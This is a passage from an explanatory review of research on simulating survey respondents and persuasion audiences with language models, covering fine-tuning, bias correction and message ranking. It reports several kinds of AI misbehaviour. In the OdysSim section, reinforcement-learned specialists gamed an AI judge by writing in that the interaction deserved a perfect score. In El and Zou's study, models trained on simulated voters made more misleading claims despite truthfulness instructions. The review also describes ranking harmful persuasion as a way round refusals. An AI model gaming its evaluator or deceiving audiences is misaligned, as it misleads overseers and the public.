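The way Verasight assigned parties could have caused much of the compression in June. It predicted party and 2024 vote with separate models based on demographics and location. In a group where 60% are Republicans and 60% voted for Trump, nearly all the real Republicans will have voted for Trump. If the two traits are drawn separately, only 60% of the simulated Republicans will have voted for him, and so will 60% of the simulated Democrats. A language model asked to answer as a Democrat who voted for Trump will reasonably give a middling answer.

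This would also explain why the June simulation pulled party groups towards an even split but not Black voters, young people or college graduates, a result Verasight calls paradoxical. Race, age and education came from real census records, so step 3 could not scramble them in the same way.

The results probably conflict partly because answers were recorded differently and partly because of the assigned parties. A direct test would use one model and one set of real respondents, record both single answers and probabilities, and compare the gaps between groups. Until someone runs that test, users should not assume that simulated gaps are too large or too small. Widening the gaps to correct for the compression Verasight found could make a simulation like Pew's even worse.

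### Forecasts and measurements

Simulated samples and real surveys both produce percentages for the same question, but Verasight concludes that simulated samples are predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. Pew holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a forecast of a future outcome, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, from a measurement of something that exists now, such as the share of voters who support the candidate today. Forecasters don't have to talk to anybody. Some predict elections quite well from the economy, the president's approval and which candidate is the incumbent.

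Real election polls combine measurement with modeling. Dimock (2026) explains in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that pollsters can record people's preferences fairly accurately but must also predict who will vote, and people are bad at predicting their own behavior. Pollsters also use statistical models to adjust for people who refuse to answer. A defender of simulation could reasonably say that polls already rely partly on models, and that simulations only rely on them more.

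If a scandal breaks tonight and people change their minds, a poll tomorrow will reflect the change, but a simulation's answers will stay the same unless somebody tells the model about the scandal. Even then, the new answers depend on the model's prediction of how people react. A simulation can therefore miss the changes in opinion that people commission polls to find. On zoning, 29% of the real people surveyed had no view, which the simulation did not show.

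Recht asks why anyone should trust the online panel over the simulation when the two disagree. Dimock warns that fake respondents, some of them run by AI, have entered cheap online polls that anyone can join. They particularly distort the results for young and Hispanic adults, so when a simulation disagrees with such a poll about young people, the poll may be wrong. This objection applies less to the Senate test, because its final benchmark was the vote count.

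For many purposes, a forecast is enough. A party deciding where to spend money wants to know which races are close, whether or not anybody has measured opinion there. If errors are as large as those in the Senate test and follow a bell curve centered on zero, a candidate with a 5-point lead in a simulation would have about a 73% chance of winning, compared with about 78% for the same lead in a polling average. Somebody who couldn't afford polls would lose little by using the simulation, provided that it did as well in other races.

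Simulations are most accurate where polls are plentiful, which limits their usefulness. Verasight admits that its good estimate of Trump's approval adds little to the latest polls. Dimock notes that some states and localities lack reliable polling. A forecast would be more useful there, but users couldn't detect a 10-point error before the votes were counted. Opinions on policy are usually not put to a vote, so checking a simulated result means asking real people. Morris suggests more modest uses that don't depend on accurate answers, such as generating fake data to find bugs in a survey's software before the interviews begin.

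## Improving simulations with survey data

Most of the simulations described so far used a model as its developer released it. Researchers who have some real survey answers can train the model on them, which can produce a better simulator, including for questions nobody has asked yet. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use people's answers to a question to correct the simulated result for that question, which improves the estimate but not the simulated respondents.

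Training might still improve simulations, despite the failures in earlier tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, limit their negative findings to models given a persona in a prompt and make no claim about fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller, specialized set of examples.

### Training a model on groups' answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how a whole group's answers divide between the options. The model gets a question and a group, and training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

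L = average over all questions and groups of Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / m(a))

Here p(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, m(a) is the probability the model assigns to that option, and the sum runs over all options. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sun and colleagues used to measure errors. As in pretraining, overconfidence can greatly increase the loss. If 70% of a group choose A and 30% choose B, the loss is 0.08 when the model predicts an even split, but 0.78 when it predicts 99% for A and 1% for B.

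Training a model on only each group's most common answer would teach it to homogenize the group. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way, the Wasserstein distance between its answer distribution and the real one fell only from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full distribution of answers cut it to 0.106.

Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with answers from 22 groups, including Southerners, Hispanic adults, Republicans and atheists. They tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

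| | Pew, best prompt | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 46%, but these figures work out to 32% to 42%. That is still a large gain, and the smallest trained model had a lower error than the largest untrained one. On the Pew questions, giving every option an equal share produces an error of 0.178 and resampling the real respondents produces 0.031, so the best trained model's error is still about three times the sampling error.

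Training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. On average, it closed 47% of the gap between the prompted Llama-2-7B's error and the sampling error for the 22 training groups, and 43% for other groups. It closed 55% of the gap for adults under 30, even though SubPOP has no age groups. It helped less with people of "other" races (28%) and Orthodox Christians (30%).

A model could get better at predicting every group's answers just by learning what survey results usually look like. To check this, Suh and colleagues compared the predictions for one education group with the real answers of the others. Among real people, groups with similar schooling give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, while the untrained model did not. The group named in the prompt therefore affects the trained model's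 answers in roughly the right way.

Small religious groups remained the hardest to simulate. After training, Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.160 for Hindus and 0.159 for Muslims, compared with 0.097 for White adults. Part of this gap comes from the surveys. Muslims were 0.7% of respondents in one Pew survey, so the percentages recorded for their answers are noisy both as training data and as a benchmark.

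Fine-tuning on survey data can apparently undo much of the damage that assistant training does to a model's spread of answers. The assistant version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 before fine-tuning, much worse than an even split. Afterwards it scored 0.109, almost level with the version with only pretraining, though it stayed further behind on the General Social Survey.

More data would improve the simulations, but slowly. A random quarter of SubPOP produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. That is about 80,000 questions, which would take more than 60 years to collect at the rate Pew's surveys supplied usable ones.

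The evidence has two important gaps. SubPOP defines each group by a single characteristic, so the tests don't show whether training helps with groups defined by more than one, such as older Black women or rural Republicans. The models generalized to new questions, but none of those questions was more recent than the newest training surveys, so the models weren't tested on events that happened after their training data ended.

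Training that improves estimates on average may also not improve them on a particular question. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested SubPOP training on two other Pew questions, with different models, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025). Its estimates of the average answer were off by 45% and 33% of the true value. Simply putting demographics in the prompt gave errors of 48% and 31%, so the training made almost no difference on these questions.

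### Training on human behavior in general

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, tried something broader. They wanted a model that behaves like a person in conversation, role-play and experiments, as well as in surveys. They started from Qwen3-8B before its assistant training, because that training makes models wordy, agreeable and alike. Their method had three stages:

1. Continue pretraining on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chatbot users' messages, movie dialogue and psychology experiments. Where a conversation did not say who was speaking, a model wrote a profile from its first 60%.
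2. Train a specialist for each of 23 tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers.
3. Collect the specialists' best answers and train a single model on them.

The final model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 64.6 out of 100 on the 23 tasks, close to GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). It was best or tied for best on eight tasks, but the other models had no special training for any of the 23.

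The gains were mostly in conversation and social skills. The task closest to a survey was predicting participants' responses in social science experiments. The model scored 75.1 on it, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.0) and barely above the ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-8B (73.6). Most tasks used at most 100 test cases, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning also taught the specialists to exploit the scoring. In one task, where another AI model judged the quality of a social interaction, the specialist added lines to the dialogue saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. In another, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the specialist learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues largely fixed both problems by adding penalties and changing the scoring. But a simulator that scores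 well with an AI judge may not behave any more like a person.

OdysSim warns that simulating average behavior better doesn't mean simulating any specific population better, and its data contains too much English and Western text. It is good evidence that training can make a model write more like a person, which matters for impersonation, but weak evidence that training makes a model more accurate about demographic groups.

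### Personas built from other data

Companies often have records of what people bought or watched but no survey answers from them. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested whether such records make good personas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each person's record, wrote a profile and guessed the person's demographics. For each group, 30 personas then stated percentages for every question, and the researchers averaged them. These are the total variation distances on the General Social Survey:

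| What the model had | Distance |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.169 |
| One characteristic, such as "You are male" | 0.151 |
| Personas from movie reviews | 0.169 |
| Personas from shopping records | 0.163 |
| Personas from a Pew survey on guns | 0.167 |
| The same, sorted into groups by their true demographics | 0.154 |

None of the personas beat a prompt with a single characteristic. On two of the four other surveys, some did slightly better, but no source was reliably better. Wrong guesses about demographics were a large part of the problem, since they could, for example, put a woman's persona among the men. Knowing the true demographics helped with every survey source.

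Answers from the same survey were the most useful. Lee and colleagues built personas from people's true demographics and their answers to 80% of the survey's questions, then used them to predict the remaining answers. These personas beat the single-characteristic prompt in all three random splits of the questions (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169), with especially large gains for small groups. But researchers must already have run most of the survey to use this method, so it only saves them from asking the last fifth of the questions.

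Published research is another possible source. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted findings from 11,638 studies to decide which traits a persona needs for a given topic. The method did well on belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but gave mixed results on income redistribution.

### Asking for words instead of numbers

Simulations can improve without more data about people. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) changed only how the model answers. The researchers, from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products, on a scale from 1 to 5.

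When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always gave 3, while real people mostly gave 4 or 5. So they had each persona say in a sentence or two how likely it was to buy the product. They turned that reply into a vector and compared it with the vectors of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. They then subtracted the lowest similarity score from all five scores and rescaled the results to total 100%.

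Suppose a reply's similarities to the five statements are 0.30, 0.32, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.44. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.14. Dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives 0% for a rating of 1, 5% for 2, 20% for 3, 40% for 4 and 35% for 5. The method keeps the ambiguity of a reply such as "I'd probably buy it" instead of reducing it to one number.

This made the spread of ratings much more realistic. The similarity between simulated and real distributions rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of products also improved, from about 80% to 90% of human retest reliability. Maier and colleagues estimated that reliability by randomly splitting each survey's participants into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings across products. That correlation was about 0.80, and the simulation's correlation with one half was 0.72,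 which is 90% of 0.80.

Like the normalized accuracy of digital twins, this percentage makes the simulation seem more accurate than it is. The surveys averaged 163 people, so each half had about 82. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, a simulation with these correlations ranks products about as well as asking 40 people about each one. That could still help a company screen hundreds of ideas.

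Even this figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys and didn't test them on new ones. Their conventional statistical model, used for comparison, reached only 65% of retest reliability, but it used only the product's category, price tier and source, while the language model had the full description.

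Removing demographics from the personas made the simulated ratings match the real distribution slightly better, but made the ranking of products much less accurate. In one test, ranking accuracy fell from 92% to 50% of retest reliability. The simulation reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but not those by gender, region or ethnicity. Only nine surveys recorded ethnicity.

The study also did not measure purchases. The products were hypothetical, and the simulation was compared with what people said they would do. A person who gives a rating of 5 may never see the product in a shop, or may find it too expensive. The simulation predicts survey answers, which may not predict sales well.

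### Correcting the estimate with real answers

Pooling a few real survey answers with many simulated ones leaves most of the simulation's bias in place. Suppose 62% of 800 simulated respondents support a policy, compared with 55% of a random sample of 200 real people. Pooling the two groups gives 60.6%. The typical error for a poll of 1,000 people would be 1.5 points, but that figure doesn't account for the simulation's bias.

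A better method uses real people to measure the bias. The researcher has the model predict the answers of the same 200 people and compares the predictions with what they said:

corrected estimate = M + (H − m)

The corrected estimate is M + (H − m), where M is the model's average prediction for a large set of people who represent the population, H is the average real answer in the small sample, and m is the model's average prediction for that sample. If M is 0.62, H is 0.55 and m is 0.61, the estimate is 0.62 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.56.

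The estimate is one point higher than the plain human average because the model predicts less support among these 200 people than in the population, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the model's bias, however large, provided that the 200 people are a random sample. If they come from an online panel full of fake respondents, the corrected estimate will be wrong too.

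With inaccurate predictions, this formula can be less precise than ignoring the model altogether. The remedy is to give the model a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = λM + (H − λm)

At λ = 0, this is just the human average. Now suppose the model's predictions are unlimited, so that M has no sampling error. If s is the standard deviation of the real answers, t that of the predictions, r the correlation between them and n the number of real people, the variance of the estimate is

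(s² − 2λrst + λ²t²) / n.

This variance is smallest at λ = rs/t, where it equals s²(1 − r²)/n. With that weight, a survey of n people is therefore as precise as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people without simulated answers. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 people give the precision of 200/0.75, or about 267.

| Correlation with real answers | What 200 people are worth, best weight | What 200 people are worth, λ = 1 |
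|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (digital twins in 19 new studies) | 208 | 125 |
| 0.50 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.67 (interview twins on six General Social Survey questions) | 363 | 303 |

The last column assumes that predictions and real answers vary equally. When the predictions get full weight, a correlation of 0.5 doesn't improve precision, and a lower one has the same effect as discarding some of the real answers. In the worked example, a weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 55.5% and reduces the typical error from 3.5 to 3.0 points.

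### How much correction gains in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested correction with 100 real answers to each of three questions. One asked what people had eaten in the past day, to estimate their average calorie intake. The other two, from Pew, asked whether people live better than their parents did and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

| How the model produced its answers | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Gain in effective sample size |
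|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 56% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Personas from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Training on earlier answers from the same people's surveys | 35% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Training on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

The errors are percentages of the true average, and the corrected figures use the best weight. Most of the large drop in error comes from the 100 people's answers. A plain average of those answers is also unbiased, and the model's average weight was only 0.05 to 0.3. The last column is the fairer measure of what the model added. At best, the model made a survey of 100 people as precise as one of 114. At full weight, it made the estimates less precise in every case.

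In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found similarly small gains on many more questions. Correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in a survey with digital twins and by 1.5% in a political survey, equivalent to adding three to seven people to a sample of 200. The best weight for the model was zero, meaning the simulation did not help, on 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second.

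### Why small subgroups gain least

Correction helps least with estimates for subgroups, which is where polls most need help. In the earlier example, two groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 support a policy. A model that got these shares exactly right would predict 0.8 for everyone in group 1 and 0.4 for everyone in group 2. Across the whole population, these predictions would have a correlation of 0.41 with real answers, so correction would make a survey of 200 people as precise as an uncorrected survey of 240. Within each group, everyone would get the same prediction, which can't distinguish supporters from opponents, so correction wouldn't make the estimate from the group's 100 respondents any more precise.

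Pollsters can get the same gain in precision for the whole population without AI by weighting their sample to match the known sizes of the two groups. A language model adds precision only if it predicts differences between people that the weights don't account for.

Models with richer personas can do that to some extent, but small groups pose further problems. A poll of 200 might include 20 adults under 30, and an estimate based on their answers has a typical error of about 11 points. Even at a correlation of 0.5, those 20 answers would be only as informative as 27, with an error of about 10 points. The researcher must also work out the best weight from just 20 answers.

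One option is to apply the correction for the whole population to every subgroup. The larger sample makes this correction more certain, but it can make estimates for some groups less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues did this for calorie intake, the error fell in six of the seven subgroups they report. It fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Where to spend the real answers

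A researcher can use survey answers both to train a model and to correct its estimates, but not the same people's answers for both. A model trained on someone's answers will predict them unusually well, so the measured gap between its predictions and the real answers will be too small. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers on diet between training and correction. The estimate had the least bias when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction.

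They recommend instead using all the answers for training if the goal is the best simulator, for instance to ask follow-up questions, because correction only adjusts the final number. A correction for one question can't be carried over to the next, and it doesn't make any simulated person more realistic.

Pollsters can also move respondents between questions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive a rule for this. If all questions matter equally and cost the same, the number of real people who answer each one should be proportional to √(s²(1 − r²)), which measures how much the model leaves unexplained. If s²(1 − r²) is 0.25 for one question and 0.09 for another, the first should get 125 of 200 answers and the second 75. This cuts the total squared error by about 6% compared with an even split.

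Nobody knows r before asking people, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted the unexplained part from each question's wording, using a statistical model trained on past surveys. Together with correction, this reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% in their two surveys, and most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. Pollsters could probably get some of that gain without a language model by asking more people the questions on which answers usually vary most, a rule statisticians have known since 1934.

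Correction also works for treatment effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes randomized experiments in which a model predicts everyone's outcome but researchers observe only some people's outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that a message raises support by 9 points in the population. In a sample of 400 real people, half of whom see the message, the measured effect is 3 points, while the model predicts 8 for the same people. The corrected estimate is 9 + (3 − 8), or 4 points.

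The estimate is unbiased, but with a sample this small, its typical error is about 5 points without the model and 4.3 points with it at a correlation of 0.5. A 4-point effect would be hard to distinguish from zero in either case. Testing reliably whether a message works still requires showing it to many real people.

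## Choosing persuasive messages with simulated audiences

A campaign with fifty drafts of an advertisement can rarely afford to test them all on people. It could show them to a simulated audience, a silicon sample that judges or reacts to messages instead of answering a survey, and pay for a real test of only the best few. This works only if the simulation predicts which messages have larger treatment effects. The three small models that Li and Ji tested predicted this poorly. GPT-4 did much better on a larger set of experiments, in a study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in Nature in 2026.

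### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that one group of participants had seen and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for the other groups and compared the averages:

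predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

Here is an invented example, with support for a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Persona | Without the message | With the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrat | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Older Democrat | 75 | 81 | +6 |
| Young Republican | 35 | 43 | +8 |
| Older Republican | 20 | 22 | +2 |
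| Average | 52.5 | 57.5 | +5 |

Suppose real people average 60 without the message and 62.5 with it, while the simulation gives 52.5 and 57.5. The simulated averages are too low by 7.5 and 5 points, but most of that error cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The simulation correctly predicts that the message helps, but it estimates an effect of 5 points when the real effect is 2.5.

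A persona also has no memory, so a researcher can test the same persona with and without a message. Real participants can't read a message and then answer as if they hadn't, so experimenters must compare different people, which adds random error. Simulation avoids this error and can give a very precise estimate of a message's effect, but that estimate can still differ from the effect on real people.

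### How well GPT-4 predicted the results

The preprint and the published version differ in several details:

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the 70 experiments | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Additional megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Effects in the megastudies | 346 | 606 |
| GPT-4 compared with human forecasters | Equal or better | Similar |

The preprint of *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. After rescaling, the predictions would account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared).

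GPT-4 could have memorized the results of published experiments, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that nobody had published or posted online before its training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the preprint and remained high in the published version. Memorizing their results can't explain this accuracy, but GPT-4 may well have read about similar experiments. That knowledge helps with familiar kinds of messages but may not carry over to new ones. For instance, digital twins reproduced a famous default effect but not a new one.

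For the comparison, the researchers averaged many human forecasters' predictions. This average is harder to beat than one political consultant's prediction, because individual errors partly cancel. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. One would expect this if their errors differ. If each has a typical error of 4 points and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 2.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 3.5 points.

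### Ranking messages within one experiment

A correlation across 70 experiments can be high even if the model can't rank the messages within any of them. Some topics are simply easier to change people's minds about, and a model gets credit for knowing which. In this invented example, the correlation is 0.92:

| | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, message A | 8 | 20 |
| Experiment 1, message B | 9 | 18 |
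| Experiment 1, message C | 10 | 16 |
| Experiment 2, message D | 0 | 4 |
| Experiment 2, message E | 1 | 2 |
| Experiment 2, message F | 2 | 0 |

The simulation correctly predicts that the first experiment has larger effects, but it ranks the messages in reverse order in both experiments, so a campaign that used it would pick the least effective message each time.

The 15 megastudies are therefore closer to what a campaign needs. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, so predicting which topics are easy does little to raise a model's score. The correlations were lower in the megastudies than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Experts apparently also find it hard to predict which of several interventions will work best. Li and Ji's climate experiment had this design too, with 11 interventions, which may partly explain why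 its results look so much worse than the 0.85.

A modest ability to rank messages can be enough to make a useful shortlist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people, and they treat exploratory work separately. Choosing which drafts to test on people is exploratory. A mistake at this stage can lead the campaign to discard a good draft, but it will still catch any bad ones when it tests the shortlist on people. Ashokkumar and colleagues also assessed this kind of use, along with pilot testing and identifying published effects that need replication.

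### Effects twice as large as the real ones

Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice their real size. GPT-4 was much more accurate than the simulated people Park and colleagues built from interviews, which typically exaggerated effects about fivefold, but the two projects used different experiments.

If the exaggeration were the same for every message, it wouldn't affect the ranking, and users could correct it by halving each prediction. The exaggeration matters more when users are deciding whether to send a message at all. Suppose an advertisement costs $100,000 to show to a million people. A predicted effect of 4 percentage points means 40,000 new supporters at $2.50 each. If the real effect is 2 points, each new supporter costs $5.

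### Accuracy by race and party

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Part of the difference by race may come from the experiments themselves. A representative sample contains far fewer Black people than white people, so the effect measured among Black participants is less certain, which lowers its correlation with any prediction.

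Sampling error in the measured effects can greatly lower the correlation, especially for small groups. Suppose true effects vary between messages with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a full sample measures each with a typical error of 2 points. Even a perfect simulation would then have a correlation of only 0.93 with the measured effects. For a group that makes up an eighth of the sample, the typical error rises to 5.7 points and the best possible correlation falls to 0.66. Sample size is less likely to explain the Republican advantage, since such samples usually contain about as many Democrats.

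The advantage is also a little surprising, because Pew's twins made especially large errors for Republicans. But Pew tested predictions of opinion levels, and a model can get those wrong while still predicting treatment effects well.

High accuracy within each group doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict which message suits which group. If a message has about the same effect on everybody, a model that predicts the national effect will be accurate for women, men, Democrats and Republicans, even if it can't predict how their responses differ. Tailoring depends on those differences, which the interview twins mostly got wrong.

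### Asking for the effect directly

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Language models turned the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies into forecasting questions. In a separate step, models predicted the size of each effect directly, without simulating respondents.

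Vivalt measured the errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that different studies could be compared. On a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, which gives these errors for the best model:

| Measure of error | Standard deviations | Percentage points on an even yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.054 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 0.093 | 4.7 |
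| Root mean square | 0.148 | 7.4 |

The model did substantially better than predicting no effect every time, and better than predicting the average effect of the other papers. Half of its errors were smaller than 0.054, but the root mean square error was nearly three times that, so some forecasts must have been far off.

For a message that changes support by 3 points, an error of 2.7 points would be almost as large as the effect, although errors are probably smaller where effects are small. These were also mostly economics studies, not comparisons of slogans. Still, the results are good evidence that current models can forecast experiments they have never seen. They also suggest that a campaign may not need personas, just as a pollster who only wants percentages can ask the model for them directly.

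### Picking out harmful messages

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether the same ability could be used to cause harm, by having GPT-4 predict which social media content would reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley interprets the result to mean that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set.

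Most safeguards focus on what a model writes. Bickley argues that developers may also need to stop people from using models to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion. That would be harder to enforce than a ban on writing such messages, because a health agency deciding which rumor to rebut first wants the same ranking as someone spreading rumors, and neither has to ask the model to write anything false. Developers would have to judge the user's purpose, perhaps from a pattern of many requests.

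Such a safeguard would also miss models that people run on their own computers, because the developers can't see how people use them. In the published version, prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also made predictions that correlated strongly with the real effects.

Simulated experiments are already easy to run. Hewitt and colleagues host a public demo that predicts treatment effects on American adults. It uses GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4 to keep costs down. GPT-4o-mini was one of the three models that did badly in Li and Ji's test, so the demo may be less accurate than the predictions in Hewitt and colleagues' study.

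### Training a model to please a simulated audience

A manipulator could go beyond choosing among existing messages and train a model to write whatever a simulated audience likes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this for sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, to see whether competition would make models less honest. The election version worked as follows:

1. A small open model (Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B) read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements.
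2. Twenty personas with short biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, wrote down their thoughts on the two statements and each chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the statement that most personas had chosen.

A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the personas' thoughts. Its loss, for each candidate, was

L = −ln P(winning statement) − Σ ln P(thoughts of persona i),

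where P is the probability that the model assigns to a text and the sum runs over the twenty personas. The personas' reasons contain more information than their choices, for instance that a pitch was convincing until it mentioned the price.

El and Zou trained on 1,024 candidates and tested on 1,024 others. In the test, the trained and untrained models each wrote a statement for the same candidate, and the personas chose between the two statements. GPT-4o then compared the statements with the biographies and flagged disinformation and populist rhetoric.

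| Model and training | Votes above 50% | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Increase in disinformation | Increase in populism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 2.4 points | 5.7% → 7.0% | 22.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, choices and thoughts | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama, choices only | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama, choices and thoughts | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 26.2% | 8.5% |

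Llama gained 4.9 points in vote share with 26.2% more disinformation, while a Qwen model gained 2.4 points with 22.3% more. The widely quoted result, a 4.9% gain with 22.3% more disinformation, combines Llama's vote gain with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

"Vote share" also overstates what the first number measures. The simulated voters chose between two statements for the same candidate, so the result shows which statement they preferred, not how many votes it would win against an opponent.

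The increase in disinformation is small in absolute terms. For the Qwen model whose disinformation rose by 22.3%, GPT-4o flagged about 58 of the 1,024 statements before training and 71 afterwards. If the two sets of statements were independent samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four. El and Zou give standard deviations, but these come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't fully reflect random variation in the statements the model wrote. All four trained models changed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

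The social media result is much stronger. After training, one version of Qwen gained 7.5 points with simulated readers, while its rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In one case it raised the death toll of a bombing from the "at least 78" in the news article to 80. Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training.

### Whether the lies won the votes

El and Zou's figures suggest that dishonesty contributed little to the models' success, at least in the elections, although they conclude that the models traded honesty for success. Even if each of the 13 extra statements with disinformation had gone from an even chance of winning each vote to a certain win, they would account for only about 0.6 points of Qwen's 2.4-point gain in vote share. For Llama's 4.9-point gain, the same calculation gives at most 0.7 points. The models must have won most of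 their extra votes with statements that GPT-4o did not flag as disinformation.

El and Zou got similar results in a second experiment, which replaced the biographies with randomly drawn demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home). The gains in the elections were larger than before, averaging 4.8 points for training on choices and 6.0 for training on choices and thoughts. Populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation in sales pitches by 18%. But disinformation did not change on average, and one model produced 12% less of it.

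El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to everybody, while effective disinformation depends on a person's worldview, which a demographic profile leaves out. They could be right, but a simpler possibility is that the original increase in disinformation was partly due to chance. Either way, the increase in populism is the better-supported finding for elections. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a fault, but it isn't necessarily deceptive, and they accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

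The models made misleading claims even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A campaign could therefore end up with false claims in its material, without asking for them, if it trains a model on an audience that doesn't check facts.

### The one test on people

All the gains so far were measured with simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini may just prefer text that resembles its own, a possibility El and Zou raise. They tested one of their models, the version of Llama trained on simulated customers' choices and thoughts, with human participants. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and said which would make them more likely to buy it.

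The human participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The margin of error is about 3 points, and more if the same participants made many of the choices, so such close agreement is partly luck. But the result is clearly above 50%, so this model learned something that appeals to people.

In the simulated test, training raised this model's rate of misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. That is far too few to explain a gain of 6 points among either audience, so the gain is not evidence that people reward deception. The model probably learned to write livelier descriptions. Participants also didn't buy anything, and El and Zou did not repeat the test for elections or social media. They note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up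 claims, so training on human feedback might produce less deception.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini to write campaign messages through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI rejected the job because of its election content. The company had no comparable rule for sales or social media. It also did not block the use of GPT-4o-mini to simulate the voters in every election experiment, even though those simulated voters were used to train models to write campaign messages.

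### Persuading simulated individuals

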